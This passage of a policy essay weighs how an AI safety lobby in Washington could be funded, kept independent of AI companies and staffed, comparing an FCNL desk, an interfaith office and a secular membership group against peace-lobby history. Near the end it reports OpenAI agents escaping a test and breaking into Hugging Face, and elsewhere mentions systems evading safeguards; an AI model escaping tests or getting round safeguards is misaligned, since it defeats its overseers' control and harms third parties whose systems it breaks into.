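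AI safety has money but few known small donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include tech workers and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million, so the cause can attract people beyond a few foundations. But Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor and donor, told Curi that he had started giving because he feared industry money would frighten candidates into silence. That reason may be weaker in 2027, when there is no federal election but a lobby still has to pay its staff.

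Voters are a more promising base for a lobby. By Gage's count, they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Many of these voters live far from the universities and tech companies where AI safety groups do most of their recruiting. A lobby that enlisted them could send constituents to meet legislators who would not listen to an effective altruist.

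However, most of them were voting about electricity bills, water and land, not about losing control of AI. A company could calm a town by building elsewhere or paying for its own power, much as moving nuclear tests underground calmed the public after 1963, but this would not make its AI any less dangerous.

Republican support is the other gap. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes an effort to persuade conservatives to support safeguards. Most of the Republicans whom Public First backed in competitive races then lost. These few losses came in a bad year for the party and are no reason to stop, since AI bills will need Republican votes in the Senate.

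### Independence and knowledge

AI safety groups find it much harder than the peace churches to stay independent of industry, because much of their side's money comes from people who make AI. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, and its employees gave to the related super PACs. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, has also led ARI. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has funded many AI safety groups, has close ties to Anthropic executives, according to Curi.

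An AI safety lobby funded mostly by one AI company would raise suspicion about what the company stood to gain, even if the lobby was right. A senator would have the same doubt about a campaign against missiles if a rival missile maker had paid for most of it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) also notes that Public First Action can keep its funders anonymous, which makes the suspicion harder to answer. ARI or Encode could publish a full list of donors and refuse money from AI companies and their senior staff, but they would probably have to shrink.

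Refusing the money would not make a group fully independent, because many of the people who know most about AI have worked for AI companies. The nearest equivalent to MCC's relief workers is a researcher who has seen a system evade its safeguards, and many such researchers own shares in the company that built it or hope to work there again. Former employees who have given up their shares are the most persuasive witnesses, but a lobby can't plan its work around resignations.

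Parents whose children were harmed by chatbots have no such conflict. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, joined the lawsuit to freeze AI development and argued that companies had already put profit ahead of children. Its experience makes it credible on chatbots, but it would need other experts to assess whether an AI system could help someone make a virus.

### Three possible offices

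A lobby for AI safety could be a desk inside FCNL, a new office shared by several faiths, or a secular organisation with paying members. The rough cost estimates below assume about $150,000 a year for an experienced employee, including benefits.

| Route | First hire | Likely yearly cost | Source of legitimacy | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI desk at FCNL | A lobbyist who has worked on AI in Congress | $250,000 | Quaker congregations and a policy they helped shape | It works only on weapons |
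| New interfaith office | A director trusted by Catholics and evangelicals | $1 million | Leaders of several large faiths | The faiths agree only on vague statements |
| Secular membership lobby | An organiser who can recruit paying members | $3 million | Voters who pay dues in many districts | Members leave and a large donor replaces them |

The desk is the cheapest option and could open within months. It would cost $250,000 a year for a lobbyist, an assistant and expenses, adding about 6% to FCNL's spending. FCNL already has the right legal form, volunteers in every state and an AI policy, though no AI lobbyist. The lobbyist could start useful work at once on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch. But FCNL's priorities for 2027 and 2028 cover weapons and not safety tests for advanced AI, so weapons work could fill the desk's time and leave none for the risk of losing control of AI. A donor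 could fund the desk for five years with $1.25 million, but Quakers would reasonably ask whether they or the donor had chosen the subject.

An interfaith office could reach many more members of Congress. The $1 million would pay for five people, with $250,000 left for rent, travel and meetings. The office's director should come from religious politics, because an AI expert can join later but can't easily get bishops and evangelical leaders to trust one another. Hertzke's example of the religious freedom coalition shows that such different groups can influence a law together. But the Catholic bishops already have their own lobbyists, and smaller churches have struggled to pay for even one, so the office might collect signatures from every faith but no funding. A secular group can work with religious leaders more cheaply, as ARI did when it published the letter from 20 of them that Rocco describes.

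The secular lobby would be the hardest to build and the most useful on the risks that the Center for AI Policy worked on. The $3 million would cover about ten staff, the Center's greatest size, and the cost of finding members and organising them. At $50 each, the lobby would need:

$3,000,000 ÷ $50 = 60,000 members

The Center had just over 2,000 newsletter subscribers. If each had paid $50, it would have raised about $100,000. It did not hold its first event in Washington for volunteers, who came from 14 universities, until February 2025, a few months before it closed. By then its network was growing, and it hoped to recruit teachers, social workers and firefighters too. An organiser hired at the start might have given it enough members to survive, or at least shown earlier that too few people were willing to pay.

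Public Citizen shows that a secular lobby can last. It began in 1971 and now claims 500,000 members and supporters, about eight times as many as the AI lobby would need. But it works on many subjects, so a member who loses interest in one still has reasons to give. A group devoted to AI could lose thousands of members in a year when AI gets little attention. If it then kept its staff by accepting a large gift from someone in the industry, it would lose much of its reason for existing.

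Public Citizen could also hire its own AI lobbyist for about the cost of the desk at FCNL. That lobbyist would be less independent of party politics than a new group might hope to be, and Republicans may not want to hear from them. Still, an existing organisation with members and reserves is a much safer place to start than another office that depends on three or four donors.

### Whether there is enough time

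Peace lobbies have often needed years to achieve anything. Some people think AI will become extremely dangerous before a new lobby could learn to work effectively. If they are right, an institution designed for slow, long-term work is the wrong thing to build.

| Campaign | Time it took | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the bunker buster | About four years | Congress removed the money |
| Repeal the Iraq authorizations | More than six years from the first House vote | Repealed |
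| Stop universal military training | Eight years | Never adopted |
| Halt all American nuclear tests | 31 years from AFSC's letter to Kennedy | A moratorium |
| Create a peace tax fund | More than 50 years so far | Nothing |

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts at most work range from the next two or three years to the middle of the century or later. None of these campaigns would have finished in two or three years, but the first three would have finished within ten. Twenty-five years would leave time for several campaigns of that length, but would not have been enough to end nuclear testing. Since even experts who follow AI closely disagree this much, it would be foolish to plan for only one of these dates.

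Old campaigns make Congress look slower than it is. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy changed within four years on 40 of the 98 issues they studied. A given lobby surely opposed some of those changes, but a narrow amendment does not always take a decade. The nuclear launch ban, for example, was a bill in 2023 and became a weaker provision in a defence bill the following year.

A new lobby can also have influence early on. FCNL was three or four years old when its coalition helped block universal military training in 1946 and 1947. But it had the great advantage of starting with an experienced director and a church nearly 300 years old. A new secular group would have to find its members and learn to lobby at the same time. If AI is moving quickly, that is a strong argument for hiring someone at FCNL or Public Citizen now rather than spending two years setting up an organisation.

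Short forecasts also give donors less reason to endow a lobby. Someone who expects a catastrophe in three years should pay for lobbyists now rather than contribute to an endowment that produces 4% a year. An endowment makes sense for a donor who expects the catastrophe in 2045, because it could help keep those lobbyists employed in ten years.

The best reply to the objection is that a standing office is most useful when a crisis makes Congress pay attention. A bill that was hopeless before the crisis may then have a chance, and a congressman who wants to act will look for someone with a draft ready. Green-Lowe made this argument for the Center. He thought the senior staff who already asked its advice would call again after a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to frighten people without causing a disaster.

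In 2026 AI safety had something close to such a lobby. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread widely online. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, lawmakers then began seeking out people they had ignored. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has warned about AI for many years, had arranged to see one member of Congress, but about six came, asking questions as basic as how much time they had.

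That is good evidence that a crisis can give advocates access to lawmakers. It is less clear that lawmakers needed a lobbying office. Soares was known as a researcher and as an author of a book on the danger, and that book had convinced Representative Greg Casar of Texas before the crisis. But members who ask what to do also need a bill, an explanation of which committee should handle it, and someone who will come back the next week. The Center had written a model bill for this purpose, but by then the organization had been closed for more than a year.

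The crisis had not produced the law that safety groups wanted. Instead, six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September promising to regulate themselves. The industry was also lobbying more. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 23% more on lobbying in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack than in the quarter before.

The Democrats who take over in January have promised to do more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Casar calling AI a top priority and Senator Ed Markey joking about the forests needed for all the subpoenas. A House majority can hold hearings without the president's help, and a small lobby could suggest witnesses and questions straight away. A binding law would need his signature or two-thirds of both chambers until January 2029. In one week, voters' concern about AI rose as much as it had in the whole previous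 year, but a pollster cited by thezvi still ranked it 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. A lobby founded on that week's alarm would probably have to work for at least two years while most voters were focused on other issues.
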